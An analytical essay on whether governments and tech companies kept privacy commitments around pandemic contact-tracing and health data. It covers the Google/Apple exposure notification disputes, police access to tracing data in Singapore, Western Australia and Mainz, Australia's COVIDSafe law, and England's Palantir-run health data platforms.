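Police who served an order on the key server's operator would get a list of random keys that every phone in the scheme could already download. The list contains no names, places or encounters. A law like Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code would not have given police more, because it can only compel an authority to hand over data it has.

The phones were a weaker point because each one held its own keys and the identifiers it had received. Investigators who seized two phones and got past their security could in principle have shown that the owners had met. Singapore's token had the same weakness.

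Some of the protection depended on rules and trust rather than technology. When a phone uploads its keys, the server can see the internet address they come from. Under the specification, the server "must not retain" such information once it has published the keys, but a health authority could have broken this rule and phones could not have detected it. The ban on collecting location data was a term in the contract that app developers accepted, which Google and Apple could enforce because they controlled the app stores. The matching ran inside the operating system, so users also relied on the two companies not to change it in a later update. The companies had said they would switch the system off when the pandemic ended, and they did so in 2023.

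### Britain and France ask for an exception

iPhones normally stop an app from using Bluetooth in the background, partly so that apps cannot track people without their knowledge. The exposure notification system was exempt. An app that sent its contact data to a central server could not use that system, so on an iPhone it worked properly only while the owner had it open.

France asked Apple to lift the restriction. *France says limitations in iOS are delaying the development of its COVID-19* (9to5Mac) quotes the government as wanting to build "a sovereign European health solution". Apple refused. On 5 May Cédric O, the minister for digital technology, complained that a company doing so well was not helping a government in a crisis. He said fighting an epidemic was "a matter for governments and not necessarily for big American companies". *France accuses Apple of refusing help with 'StopCovid'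 app* (Kar-Gupta and Rose, 2020) notes that Apple's system ran on only about 21 percent of phones in France, so the drawbacks of going ahead without Apple were tolerable. The government released StopCovid on 2 June.

Britain had far more iPhones. Its health service also wanted a central view of contacts, and ITPro's *NHS ‘locked in standoff’ with Big Tech over coronavirus app* described the dispute in April. When Apple and Google would not give way, the NHS tried out its own app on the Isle of Wight in May. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, abandoned it on 18 June. PoliticsHome's *NHS coronavirus app to be scrapped after only detecting 4% of contacts* reports that in field tests the NHS app detected 4 percent of contacts on iPhones and 75 percent on Android phones, against 99 percent for the Google and Apple technology. Hancock said his app would not work "because Apple won't change their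 system", according to Buchan's *Coronavirus* (2020), but the government's own notice, *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced*, mentioned problems with both systems. The replacement, which used the companies' technology, launched in England and Wales on 24 September, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS COVID-19 app launches across England and Wales* (2020).

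By the definitions used here, the companies kept their commitment. They refused when two large governments pressed them to relax it during the first wave, even though refusing was embarrassing then. How far this shows they are reliable depends on what they would have done without the commitment. It suited their interests, which is probably a large part of why they kept it. Apple had restricted background Bluetooth before the pandemic, and privacy was part of how it sold its phones. Neither company expected any revenue from exposure notification, so relaxing the rule would have gained them little except goodwill from ministers. And if they had made an exception for France, they would have found it hard to refuse governments with worse records.

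### The blocked update of April 2021

The second British dispute concerned check-in data, the records of which venues a person has entered and when. Users of the new NHS app could scan a QR code at the door of a pub or shop, and the list of their visits was stored only on their phone. If officials identified a venue as a source of infection, they sent its details to every phone, and each phone checked them against its own list.

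The government planned an app update for 8 April 2021, just before shops and outdoor hospitality in England reopened. It would have asked people who tested positive to upload their list of venues, so that other visitors could be warned without waiting for local officials to act. According to *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles with blockage of English COVID contact-tracing* (Meyer, 2021), Google and Apple stopped the update from reaching the app stores, and the health department said only that the feature "has been delayed". Sharing would have been voluntary, but the terms made no exception for consent. As quoted by 9to5Google, they required that apps using the system "not share location data from the user's device with the public health authority".

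Silicon Republic's *Why have Apple and Google blocked the NHS Covid app update?* points out that the companies had told the public the same thing in their published FAQ. So the block kept a promise to users as well as enforcing a contract with the NHS. It also had a downside, since faster venue warnings might have been useful that month. Ministers were understandably annoyed, because the change was modest, optional and meant for public health, but most accounts of function creep begin with a change like that.

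Scotland had collected the same kind of data since December 2020 without breaking any rule, because it put check-ins in a separate app. Under the companies' limit, governments could therefore still gather venue histories, but they could not add them to an app that people had installed on the understanding that it did not collect location.

### Norway's Smittestopp

Norway's first app, Smittestopp, had no such limit. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health launched it on 16 April 2020. It collected GPS positions as well as Bluetooth contacts and stored both centrally for 30 days. The institute wanted the data both to trace contacts and to study how the population moved, and users could not agree to one use without the other.

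On 12 June the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, an independent regulator, gave notice that it intended to ban the app from processing personal data. It considered the intrusion disproportionate because few Norwegians were infected by then and too few people used the app for it to do much good. The institute disagreed and said that stopping would weaken the country's preparedness, but on 15 June it suspended collection and announced that it would delete everything it had gathered. The next day, Amnesty International named the app among the most invasive it had examined, alongside those of Bahrain and Kuwait. In December Norway released a new Smittestopp that used the Google and Apple system.

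A regulator with legal powers achieved in Norway roughly what two companies achieved in Britain. The main difference is that the regulator acted after the data had been collected. For two months the institute held records of the movements of several hundred thousand people, who depended on it to delete those records properly. Low infection rates also made it easier to comply in June than it would have been in March.

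### Failures in the software

Technical limits protect privacy only if the code implements them correctly. In February 2021 Joel Reardon of AppCensus, a company that tests what apps do with personal data, told Google about a flaw in the Android version of exposure notification. The software was writing the identifiers that a phone broadcast and received to the phone's system log, a running record that engineers use to diagnose faults. Ordinary apps cannot read the log, but many of the apps that manufacturers and network operators preinstall can.

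A company that gathered logs from enough phones could have matched the identifiers one phone sent with those another received, and so worked out part of the network of who had been near whom. The design was meant to prevent this. Reardon thought that removing a line of code would fix the flaw. Google did not fix it when he reported it, and the news site The Markup published the story on 27 April. Google then said that it was already distributing a fix and had no sign that anyone had used the data. Reardon had no evidence of misuse either, and found no similar problem on iPhones.

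The commitment to keep contact data on the phone was broken in one sense, because other companies' software could access the data, though nobody is known to have taken it. In their April 2020 statement, the scientists had asked for public inspection of every component, including those supplied by companies. Google had published only parts of its Android code, and the flaw went unreported for most of a year.

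North Dakota's Care19 app was a simpler failure. From April 2020 the state promoted it as a diary of places visited, which residents could consult if they fell ill. ProudCrowd, the small company that made it, promised in its privacy policy not to share location data with third parties unless the user consented or the law required it. In May the privacy company Jumbo found that the app was sending Foursquare, a location-data business, users' locations and an identifier that advertisers use to recognise a phone. ProudCrowd had used Foursquare's software to name the places users visited. Foursquare said it had discarded the data, and ProudCrowd revised its policy.

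Care19 did not use the Google and Apple system, whose terms would have forbidden it to collect location. (In August, North Dakota released a separate app that did use the system.) Care19's promise existed only in its privacy policy. The developer broke it by adding a ready-made component without checking that the policy was still true, not in response to an emergency or a government demand.

### Who should have decided

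The main complaint against Google and Apple is that two companies overruled elected governments on a question of public health. The complaint is strong in France, where the data protection authority gave its opinion on StopCovid on 24 April 2020 (Freshfields, *Contact tracing apps in France*, 2020) and both houses of parliament voted for the app in late May. Apple's rule had gone through no comparable process, and the French had no body to appeal to.

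Health officials also lost information they had good reasons to want. The companies' system could not show them where infections were happening or whether people who received a warning stayed at home. At first, officials could not count the warnings either. The system also excluded GPS and other sensors that might have helped determine whether a contact took place indoors, where the virus spreads more easily. Rivest and colleagues report that some health authorities "chafed" under the restrictions, while others were overwhelmed by the choices that remained. A design document from the Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport, which built its app on the system, mentions "suboptimal workarounds" and a plan to keep reviewing whether the system was still the right choice.

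Defenders of the companies reply that elected institutions were divided. The European Parliament had voted overwhelmingly on 17 April for storing contact data on phones, and Germany, where PEPP-PT had its strongest support, switched to the decentralised approach later that month. Governments also remained free to build whatever app they liked, and Apple denied France only an exemption from a restriction that applied to every other app.

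The companies later provided some of the missing data without abandoning the design. From December 2020 health authorities could receive totals, such as the number of warnings issued, from users who agreed to contribute. Each phone split its answer into random-looking shares and sent them to two separate organisations. Neither could read an individual answer, but together they could add up the totals, with random error added to hide any one person's contribution. Rivest and colleagues describe this as workable but limited, since it gave only a minimum figure for how many warned people later tested positive. Some countries learned more by recording whether people had come for a test because of the app. That suggests officials could have had much of the useful information without a central record of contacts.

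Levy's fear of false alarms also looks less justified in hindsight. The companies later let users report a positive result without a code from a health authority, and in some regions these reports made up 30 to 50 percent of uploads. Rivest and colleagues found no sign of widespread abuse and knew of no successful large-scale attack on the system's privacy or security. However, they note that nobody had studied self-reporting in depth. Several of them had also helped build such systems, so the finding is encouraging but not conclusive.

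The complaint about legitimacy remains. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group that supported the companies' decision to block the update, said their ability to stop a government "should make us concerned", but he was more worried by a government that treated privacy assessments as bureaucracy. His position is reasonable for 2021, but it depends on the companies having made the right choice. The same control over phones would have let them refuse a well-designed public system, or quietly grant a government the access they denied to France. Rivest and colleagues recommend a standing international group of experts to work out such questions before the next pandemic. The group would give health authorities a forum for their objections, although the companies would still control the operating systems.

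## 2020 to 2022: police requests for contact tracing and check-in data

The servers behind the Google and Apple system held no records that could show police who had met whom. Many governments chose systems that stored such records, including names, phone numbers, times and places. In Singapore and Western Australia, criminal procedure laws from before the pandemic determined who could demand them.

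### Why a minister's word did not bind the police

Section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code, the power that Balakrishnan had overlooked, lets police order whoever has the data, whether a phone's owner or a ministry, to hand it over. The officer does not need permission from the minister who promised that nobody else would see the data, and the recipient cannot cite that promise as a reason to refuse. In Western Australia, refusing such an order without a reasonable excuse was an offence, so health officials risked prosecution if they kept the state premier's promise.

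Only another law that expressly overrides the general power can change this. Australia's federal government made such a rule for its own app two days before the launch in April 2020. Singapore passed one in February 2021 and Western Australia in June 2021, both after police had asked for data.

A government that does not want to limit police access to the data can at least say so. Balakrishnan said in February 2021 that if he had added "subject to prevailing legislation" to his assurance the previous June, Parliament would not have been debating it. He was probably right, though few users would have understood from that phrase that detectives could read their contacts. Western Australia's app had such a caveat. According to *When Trust Fails Purpose* (Morris and Bunn, 2023), a law-journal study of the case, the app's original privacy policy allowed disclosure to bodies legally entitled to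 the data. The premier's announcement did not mention this.

### Singapore: a request in May, a promise in June

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. Phones kept their contact records for 25 days, and a user who tested positive uploaded them by entering a PIN from the health ministry. The privacy statement on the programme's website said the data would be used only for contact tracing, according to LKYSPP (2021), a commentary from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy.

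Ministers gave their firmest assurances in June 2020, a month after the police requested data for the murder inquiry. KASU's *Singapore says COVID-19 contact tracing data can be requested by police* (2021) quotes Balakrishnan saying that the app and its data were "purely for contact tracing, period". Lawrence Wong, then education minister, said the government did not intend to use the app or token to catch people breaking rules.

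Balakrishnan later gave Parliament a chronology, which the Singapore news site Mothership (2021) reported. In late October 2020 a member of the public asked him whether he was sure the police could not use the data in murder cases. His staff checked and told him that the code applied and that the police had already made one request. He and his cabinet colleagues then discussed several times whether to exempt the data. In early December Christopher de Souza, a member of Parliament, submitted a question on the subject, and Desmond Tan answered it on 4 January.

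The police had known about their request all along, and Siew (2021), in *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good*, found it worrying that they had not thought to tell the minister. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, the opposition politician Sylvia Lim (2021) asked why nobody in government had corrected the assurances for so many months.

The last ten weeks are the hardest to excuse, because by then the minister responsible knew the promise was wrong. In November the government made the next stage of reopening depend on 70 percent of the population signing up. According to *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether* (Singh, 2021), sign-ups were around 50 percent in early December and reportedly reached 70 percent on the 21st. Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition, told Parliament that some Singaporeans suspected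 officials of withholding the information until they met the target. He offered no evidence, and Balakrishnan gave the embarrassing October date himself when Singh asked for it. Even so, about a fifth of the population signed up in a few weeks when the government knew its description of the programme was false.

The police therefore overrode the commitment in May 2020, and the January 2021 statements came too late to count as a revision. In his closing speech in the February debate, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, Tan (2021) said that the suspect's phone did not have the app and that the police had obtained no useful data. Fortune (2021) reported that public support for the programme suffered anyway.

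### The law of February 2021

Parliament passed the government's bill on 2 February, a day after its introduction. Under the Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), public bodies could use identifiable tracing data only for contact tracing, and the police could demand it only for serious offences. The bill listed seven categories:

- unlawful use or possession of explosives, firearms, corrosive substances or dangerous weapons
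- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately inflicting life-threatening injuries
- drug offences punishable by death
- escape from custody by someone likely to cause imminent harm
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault

These limits applied despite any other written law, a provision the June 2020 promise had lacked. They covered data collected before the law as well as after it. Anyone who received an order outside the seven categories could lawfully refuse it, and only Parliament could add to the list of crimes. An official who misused the data faced up to two years in prison or a fine of up to S$20,000, four times the maximum fine Tan had cited in January.

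The oversight was weaker. When a member of Parliament suggested an independent channel for complaints, Balakrishnan replied that an official of the Government Data Office would investigate them. Lim also pointed out that the last category covered serious sexual assault "such as" rape, which seemed to leave room for other offences. Instead of offering more precise wording, Tan gave another ministerial assurance, that the category covered only rape and sexual assault by penetration, although the debate was about what such assurances were worth.

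Singh would have preferred to restore the original promise, but his Workers' Party supported the bill because it left the police with much less power than the code had given them. The Progress Singapore Party voted against it.

### What Singapore deleted and what it kept

The 2021 law required the government to stop collecting data and delete it once a minister decided the systems were no longer needed. It set no date for that decision. In February 2023 the government told people they could uninstall the app and return their tokens. By then the health ministry had deleted the identifiable data from its servers, according to Mothership (2023), but the government kept registration details in case a new variant required a restart.

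Eleven months later, the government formally ended TraceTogether and SafeEntry, Singapore's system for recording visits to public places. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) announced that ministers had decided the systems would not be needed after 5 January 2024, and that the government had deleted the remaining data, including the registration details, by 1 February. The government kept Balakrishnan's promise to shut TraceTogether down after the pandemic, though by then it was giving up very little.

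The exception was the data from the May 2020 murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely. Their reason is fair, since a convicted person may challenge the verdict many years later and the police may then have to disclose what they hold. But keeping the data contradicts what Balakrishnan said in 2021. In January he said that the police would delete the data if it proved to be of no use, according to The Star's *Singapore used contact tracing data in case involving murder* (2021). In February he said that they would delete data from criminal investigations once the court proceedings were over. The minister had again promised more than the law required, and the police followed the law. The statute's deletion duty covered the tracing systems and records used for contact tracing, not police files.

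Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) called for an audit of the deletion, noting that erasing data from a server is more complicated than dragging files to a bin. The systems had also held records on about ten million visitors to Singapore.

### Western Australia: compulsory check-ins

Western Australia launched its check-in app, SafeWA, on 25 November 2020. When users checked in at a venue, the app sent their name, phone number, location and time of arrival to a central database. Mark McGowan, the premier, posted on Facebook that the data would "only be accessible by authorised Department of Health contact tracing personnel". The government said in a press release that officials would keep the records for 28 days and not use them for any other purpose.

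From 5 December people had to register at certain venues, through the app or on paper. Anyone who refused faced up to twelve months in prison or a fine of up to A$50,000. Christopher Dawson, who was both the state's emergency coordinator and its police commissioner, issued the directions that made registration compulsory.

A week later, a gunman shot dead Nick Martin, a former leader of the Rebels motorcycle gang, at a speedway in Perth. Police obtained an order for the check-in records within two days and received them on 23 December. McGuirk reports in *Police in Australia co-opted COVID-19 apps to fight crime* that the records covered 2,439 racegoers. Morris and Bunn report 1,639 check-ins at the speedway and more than 2,400 people across all the app data that police received, so McGuirk's figure may be the overall total.

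By late May 2021 the police had sought SafeWA data seven times and received it three times. The investigations included a stabbing, a possible breach of quarantine, and an assault that left someone with a cut lip. The assault case shows that police can use a general power to seek such data even for minor offences when no law sets a threshold of seriousness.

On 12 March 2021 the head of the health department wrote to Dawson to object, warning that police access could damage public confidence in the app. Dawson replied a week later, citing advice from the state's solicitor that the orders were lawful. ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times* reports that the health department also disclosed the requests to the state's auditor general, who had asked who was using the data. The Conversation's *Police debacle leaves the McGowan government battling to rebuild public trust*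 notes that the government knew by April but did not tell the public until mid-June.

McGowan asked the police to stop using check-in data, and they refused (iTnews, *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*). Dawson said he made no apology for lawfully seeking witnesses to a murder and a stabbing (Batemans Bay Post, *Top WA cop defends accessing tracing data*). So McGowan, the head of an elected government, could not get his own police force to honour his promise without changing the law.

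Western Australia's government then introduced a bill on 15 June, and Parliament passed it on 17 June. The new law banned the use of check-in data for general criminal investigations, including any data collected since 5 December, and set a maximum penalty of three years in prison. Western Australia thus cut back police powers to match its promise, whereas Singapore had revised its promise to bring it closer to existing police powers. The attorney general said that the government was keeping its commitment, which was true after June, but the police had overridden that commitment in December.

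The government had a practical reason to act. By mid-2021 the police had not fined anyone for failing to check in, so the system depended on people's willingness to use it. Morris and Bunn argue that the state could have passed the law at the start, since it was short and passed quickly. The state also had a model to follow, because the federal app already had its own law when the head of the state's health department signed an agreement on the use of the app's data in August 2020.

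Burke and colleagues found that police in the Australian states of Queensland and Victoria had also sought check-in data, and both states later tightened their rules.

### Mainz: a request despite a ban

Section 28a of Germany's Infection Protection Act had restricted contact data to contact tracing since November 2020, before the country's best-known case of a police request. Many restaurants and bars collected the data through Luca, a privately developed app that visitors used to check in. According to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022), Luca encrypted the records, and the local health office and the venue both had to agree before anyone could read them.

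In November 2021 a man suffered severe head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz and later died. Police and prosecutors looking for witnesses asked the city's health office for the restaurant's Luca records. The office obtained and passed on the details of 21 people, whom the police then contacted. The National's *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022) reports that the health office apparently simulated an infection to release the data. Luca's encryption protected the records against outsiders but could not be used to verify the health office's reason for requesting them.

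The company behind Luca said it often received requests from law enforcement and routinely refused them. According to a written question in the Abgeordnetenhaus Berlin, the city's parliament, police in Baden-Württemberg had also asked health offices for Luca data. The Mainz request succeeded because a public office with access to the data cooperated.

At first, everyone involved seemed to agree this was unlawful. The Mainz prosecutors said they had no legal basis for the request and expressed regret. The state's data protection commissioner, Dieter Kugelmann, opened proceedings. He said the act clearly ruled out any other use, and that the authorities had either not known the law or disregarded it (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*, 2022).

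Two months later, the prosecutors' superiors at the chief prosecutor's office in Koblenz reviewed the file and disagreed, finding the access lawful. The state's justice ministry reported this to the state parliament (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022). The minister offered to give the office's reasons only in a closed session because the investigation was still open.

The same review covered four cases in which investigators had used paper contact lists. The office approved the use of the lists in three cases, two attempted killings and a gang theft, because it judged the crimes serious enough to outweigh the privacy of the people listed. It rejected the fourth, in which police had used a contact slip to identify a man who had sexually insulted a waitress. In effect, German prosecutors read an exception for serious crimes into their statute, much like the one Singapore's Parliament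 had debated and written into law.

The minister said such questions were for the courts, and he saw no need to clarify the law because the rules on collecting contact data had just lapsed. The police and the health office overrode a statutory limit if Kugelmann was right, but the limit was much weaker than it looked if the Koblenz office was right.

### The case for police access

Singapore's ministers made the fullest argument for police access. Tan asked Parliament to imagine that terrorists had attacked and police were trying to prevent a second attack, when proximity data might quickly identify the rest of the group. Balakrishnan gave the example of parents who find their kidnapped child's token and beg the police to unlock it. "Which one of you would refuse?" he asked. Since police can obtain bank and phone records, it also seems odd to exempt a list of Bluetooth contacts.

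One reply is that a bank keeps records for its own business, whereas people created tracing records because a government asked them to, or in Western Australia required them to, for the sake of public health. Singh objected on more practical grounds. The police already had cameras, seized phones, witnesses and forensic evidence, and he doubted that convenience justified risking cooperation during an epidemic. Lim added that the data would be patchy, because people switched off Bluetooth or left their tokens at home.

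The known cases support the sceptics. Singapore's single request yielded nothing useful. In Perth, McGuirk reports, the killer got in and out through a hole in the fence and presumably never checked in. Detectives caught him using phone location data, security footage, shoe prints and a gunsmith's records. No court has heard evidence that the check-ins helped. But these are only a few cases, and none was a kidnapping or a planned attack. Police access that rarely helps may still be worth having if it occasionally saves a life.

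A narrow exception is therefore defensible, particularly with the safeguards Tan described: a request from an officer of at least inspector rank, approval by the criminal investigation department, and a log of everyone who viewed the data. A government should announce the exception before people join. Some Singaporeans told Singh they would have accepted the exception for seven categories of crime if the government had stated it from the beginning.

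Such an exception is also hard to keep narrow. During the February debate, several members wanted to add molestation and crimes against children or vulnerable people. Tan agreed that the data would help solve such crimes, but he considered them less serious than the seven categories. He offered no principle for deciding where the list should stop and called the decision a "judgement call".

### COVIDSafe: the law came first

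Australia's federal government decided against a police exception from the start. It launched COVIDSafe, a voluntary Bluetooth app, on 27 April 2020. The health minister had already issued a rule restricting the data to contact tracing, under a statute that let the rule override any other Australian law. Parliament replaced the rule with an act that took effect on 16 May. Police could use the data only to investigate breaches of the app's privacy rules.

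The act made it a crime to collect, use, disclose or decrypt the data for other purposes, punishable by up to five years in prison. It also made it an offence to require anyone to install the app, or to upload a person's data without consent, which protected people from employers and shopkeepers as well as from the state. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, gained the power to inspect federal and state health authorities and had to report every six months.

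The first of these reports, *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2020* (Falk, 2020), recorded eleven enquiries and no complaints. The office had contacted an estate agent and a sporting body about possible breaches, and both stopped the conduct in question.

The same report disclosed that intelligence agencies had collected some COVIDSafe data. iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months* explains that an agency carrying out a warrant might be unable to take the material it was entitled to without also taking app data. The inspector-general who oversees the agencies would not say which of them had collected the data, but found no evidence that any had decrypted or used it. The act allowed incidental collection as long as the agency deleted the data as soon as practicable, though Burke and colleagues call the collection a breach. Falk's final report,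 *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022* (2022), again found no evidence of use and said that the agencies were taking reasonable steps to quarantine and delete the data. The public has to rely on the inspector-general for these findings, but Singapore had no comparable outside check on its police.

The regulator found that state health authorities generally complied with the act but identified 20 medium and 23 low privacy risks. One risk arose because the three authorities that had used the data had copied some of it into their own paper or electronic records.

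The health minister ended the programme on 16 August 2022. The health department disconnected phones from the central store that day, and on 30 September it deleted the store and its backups. OAIC (2022) examined the department's evidence, interviewed staff and found that it had fully complied with its duties to stop collecting data and to delete it, but only partly with its duty to notify users. The department had told users about the deletion and asked them to remove the app, but most of its messages left out the statement, required by the act, that the app could no longer collect data. The department then corrected its website.

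COVIDSafe therefore has the best formal record of these systems, but it faced little pressure. According to Burke and colleagues, the app found only two infected people whom health officials would not have found otherwise, and a new government scrapped it as a waste of money. Between mid-November 2021 and mid-May 2022, no user who tested positive uploaded any data, so even with full access to the central store, police would have found millions of registrations but hardly any recent contacts.

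## 2020 to 2026: health records shared under emergency orders in England and the United States

Police in Singapore, Western Australia and Mainz used data collected for the pandemic response. In England, the health service itself found that its emergency systems were also useful for managing waiting lists and for research. The records were more sensitive than lists of contacts, since they included test results, diagnoses and data from family doctors. In the United States, federal agencies hired the same software company as the English health service, bought phone location data and stopped enforcing part of the health-privacy law.

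### The notices that set aside confidentiality

Doctors in England owe their patients a duty of confidence, which normally stops them from sharing identifiable information without consent. The Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002 make an exception for infectious disease. Regulation 3(3) permits health bodies to share such information, and regulation 3(4) lets the health secretary order them to. In March 2020 Matt Hancock, then health secretary, issued four orders under regulation 3(4), known as COPI notices. *COPI notices extended until March 2022* (Mitchell, 2021) explains that the notices covered any "COVID-19 purpose", which included planning and research as well as public health.

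The notices were due to expire on 30 September 2020. The government extended them four times and let them lapse on 30 June 2022, 21 months after the original expiry date. Each extension needed only a minister's decision, whereas in Israel a Knesset committee had to approve at least every second renewal of phone tracking.

*COPI Notice extension*, a bulletin sent out before the final deadline, told outside researchers to find another lawful basis, such as patients' consent, or delete all identifiable information. The expiry changed much less for NHS England, which runs the health service. Its privacy notice, *NHS COVID-19 Data Store*, says that hospitals and other bodies no longer had to send NHS England confidential data but could lawfully continue to, because regulation 3(3) was still in force.

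Family doctors (GPs) also had to share data again. The *Notice under Regulation 3(4) of the Health Service (Control of Patient Information)* (2022), issued that October, required practices using either of two record systems to keep sharing data until 30 April 2023, when another notice replaced it. Pulse's *Pandemic changes to national data sharing of patient information to continue* reported that a scheme letting practices share records for patients' direct care would also continue. The main notices ended, but much of the sharing that began under them continued.

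### The Data Store and the promise about its data

NHS England set up the COVID-19 Data Store in March 2020 so that officials could see where infections were rising and where hospitals were short of beds or ventilators. It ran on Microsoft's cloud. Palantir, an American data-analysis company that also works for armed forces, intelligence agencies and US immigration enforcement, supplied its Foundry software, which links separate datasets and displays the results. Staff from the artificial intelligence company Faculty and the consultancies McKinsey and Deloitte also worked with the data under contract.

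NHS England received some records, including laboratory tests, in identifiable form. It pseudonymised them, replacing details such as names with codes, before adding them to the store. Its privacy notice says the result "does not identify any individual" but also calls it personal data. Because a code keeps all of one patient's records together, someone who already knows a few facts about a patient may be able to work out which records are theirs. Neil Bhatia, a GP and data protection expert, told openDemocracy, a political news site, that the data was still both personal and confidential. It was still personal under British data protection law, although Bhatia was describing a risk rather than a known leak.

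The main commitment was the health department's statement that, once the emergency had ended, "data will either be destroyed or returned in line with the law", as quoted by the campaign group Good Law Project. The group says this did not happen.

The wording gave the government a lot of room because it set no date and let the government decide when the emergency was over. The word "returned" also weakened the promise, because the NHS had controlled the data all along. If Palantir handed everything back and NHS England retained the data, the government could say it had kept its word, though few patients would have understood the promise that way. According to its notice, NHS England went on processing the data for Covid purposes after June 2022. The notice contains no dated account of deletion like the one Australia's privacy regulator checked for COVIDSafe.

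### From £1 to £330 million

Palantir charged £1 for its first three months of work and about £1 million for a short extension in the summer of 2020. That December it signed a two-year contract worth £23.5 million, as City A.M.'s *NHS hits back in legal row over £23m data deal with Palantir* reports. openDemocracy sued, saying it feared "mission creep well beyond the pandemic". It said the new contract already covered other matters, including Brexit.

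The case ended in 2021 without a ruling, and the two sides disagreed about who had won. According to openDemocracy's account, republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *We’ve won our lawsuit over UK govt's £23m NHS data deal*, the government had promised not to extend Palantir's contract beyond Covid without consulting the public, and had agreed to ask juries of patients whether such companies should have a long-term role in the NHS. An official spokesperson called the claim "completely spurious" and said the campaigners had dropped it because they could not win, according to ITPro's *Gov 'forced into major U-turn' on NHS deal with Palantir*. Both accounts could be true, since claimants often drop weak cases in return for concessions. But the dispute left the public with no agreed text for judging what came next.

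NHS England was soon using Palantir's software for more than Covid. *Federated Data Platform Programme* (Dunn, 2024), the health department's formal assessment of the successor system, mentions pilots on the existing platform that helped hospitals coordinate planned operations. Waiting lists had grown because of the pandemic, so officials could argue that this work was still part of the response. Patients who had read in 2020 that the data store would help with ventilators and bed capacity might not have considered planned operations part of that response.

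The replacement took longer than planned, and HSJ's *NHSE pays £11.5m to extend Palantir data contract* reports that NHS England extended Palantir's contract to cover the delay. In June 2023 Palantir received a further 12-month contract, worth about £25 million, to move the products built during the pandemic to whichever company won the new tender. In November 2023 NHS England awarded the Federated Data Platform contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years, to a consortium led by Palantir. The entry in Contracts Finder, the government's contract register, *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2025), lists a value of £182 million for the period to February 2027.

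### A new platform or the old one

The platform resulted from an independent competition, separate from the earlier contracts, as NHS England's *Procurement* page states. It also succeeded the Data Store, as trade journalists reported in articles such as Computer Weekly's *NHS data platform costing £480m to supersede Covid-19 data store underway*.

The tender was open to any eligible supplier, and the design is different. According to the House of Commons Library briefing *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), the new platform sits on top of hospitals' existing databases and doesn't copy everything into one central store. Each hospital trust or regional health board controls its own version. NHS England runs a national version, and local bodies are meant to remove names and NHS numbers from the data they share with it.

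But much of the old system carried over. Dunn writes that the platform would replace Foundry's existing functions, including those for Covid vaccinations and stocks of protective equipment. The contract between NHS England and Palantir defines "Legacy Products" as tools that ran on the earlier national platform. NHS England's *Contract explainer* confirms that the new platform is based on Foundry. Palantir was therefore largely moving its own products from one version of its software to another.

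The Federated Data Platform was therefore procured separately but kept the emergency system's software and many of its functions. None of these documents shows that the patient records in the Data Store were also transferred, so critics who treat the two as a single database claim more than the evidence supports.

The emergency work also helped justify the permanent system. Dunn argues that the pilots brought significant benefits and that NHS England could not extend them without the new platform. This resembles the ratchet effect, though most patients would support using the software to shorten waiting lists.

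### The platform in 2026

The health minister Preet Kaur Gill told a parliamentary hearing that 139 hospital trusts were using the platform by June 2026 and that it had helped 100,000 patients to have procedures (Health and Social Care Committee, *Federated Data Platform*, 2026). Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told the same hearing that it was hard to be sure of the benefits because nobody had yet evaluated what would have happened without the platform. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, pointed out that software can shorten a waiting list by removing people who have died or already had treatment, which doesn't mean anyone else is seen sooner.

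The contract forbids Palantir to sell NHS data or use it to train an AI model, and the data must stay in the United Kingdom. *Why Palantir's UK Health Data System Matters Beyond Surveillance Fears* (Yan and Sethi, 2026) cites experts who warn that the platform would give a future government the technical means for mass surveillance. The contract offers little protection against that, because it restricts only what Palantir may do on its own account. Palantir processes the data on the NHS's instructions, which a government could change. The law on confidentiality and data protection is a stronger safeguard, but Parliament can change that too.

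A more specific commitment had already failed. Some of the data passes through the National Data Integration Tenant, where staff remove identifying details, before it reaches NHS England's national platform. The official privacy risk assessment said only NHS England's own staff could see identifiable records there. In spring 2026 the Financial Times reported an internal plan to give Palantir's staff "unlimited access" to the tenant, replacing case-by-case approval, according to Digital Health's *Palantir to be granted ‘unlimited access’ to NHS patient data*.

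The National Data Guardian, an official who advises the health service on the use of patient data, had reviewed the assessment and said she had not known that contractors had access. NHS England admitted the error and apologised in its *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification*. Three Palantir engineers had administrative access, and as of 15 June another 33 engineers from various suppliers could see parts of the area for particular projects. NHS England said it checked their activity monthly and that they did not routinely look at patient data.

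Gill first told the committee that she was "very sorry that happened" and later called it a clarification of who had access, not a mistake. An NHS official added that the website had described suppliers' access correctly since January 2024. That makes deliberate concealment less likely, but the assessment the watchdog had checked was still wrong. Like Balakrishnan's assurance in Singapore, it described a limit that did not exist. NHS England overrode its commitment, apparently without anyone deciding to. The watchdog could do little except ask questions, since she has no power to investigate or enforce anything. In her July update, the National Data Guardian (2026) said she could not independently verify NHS England's explanation that the access was necessary.

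### The contract that would have ended by itself

Journalists and campaigners spent much of 2026 discussing a "break clause" that would let the government leave the contract early. Ben Coleman, a member of the committee, argued that there was no such clause. The government had committed to three years, up to March 2027, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice. The contract would end if ministers did nothing, so in effect it had a sunset clause. Gill agreed with Coleman's description.

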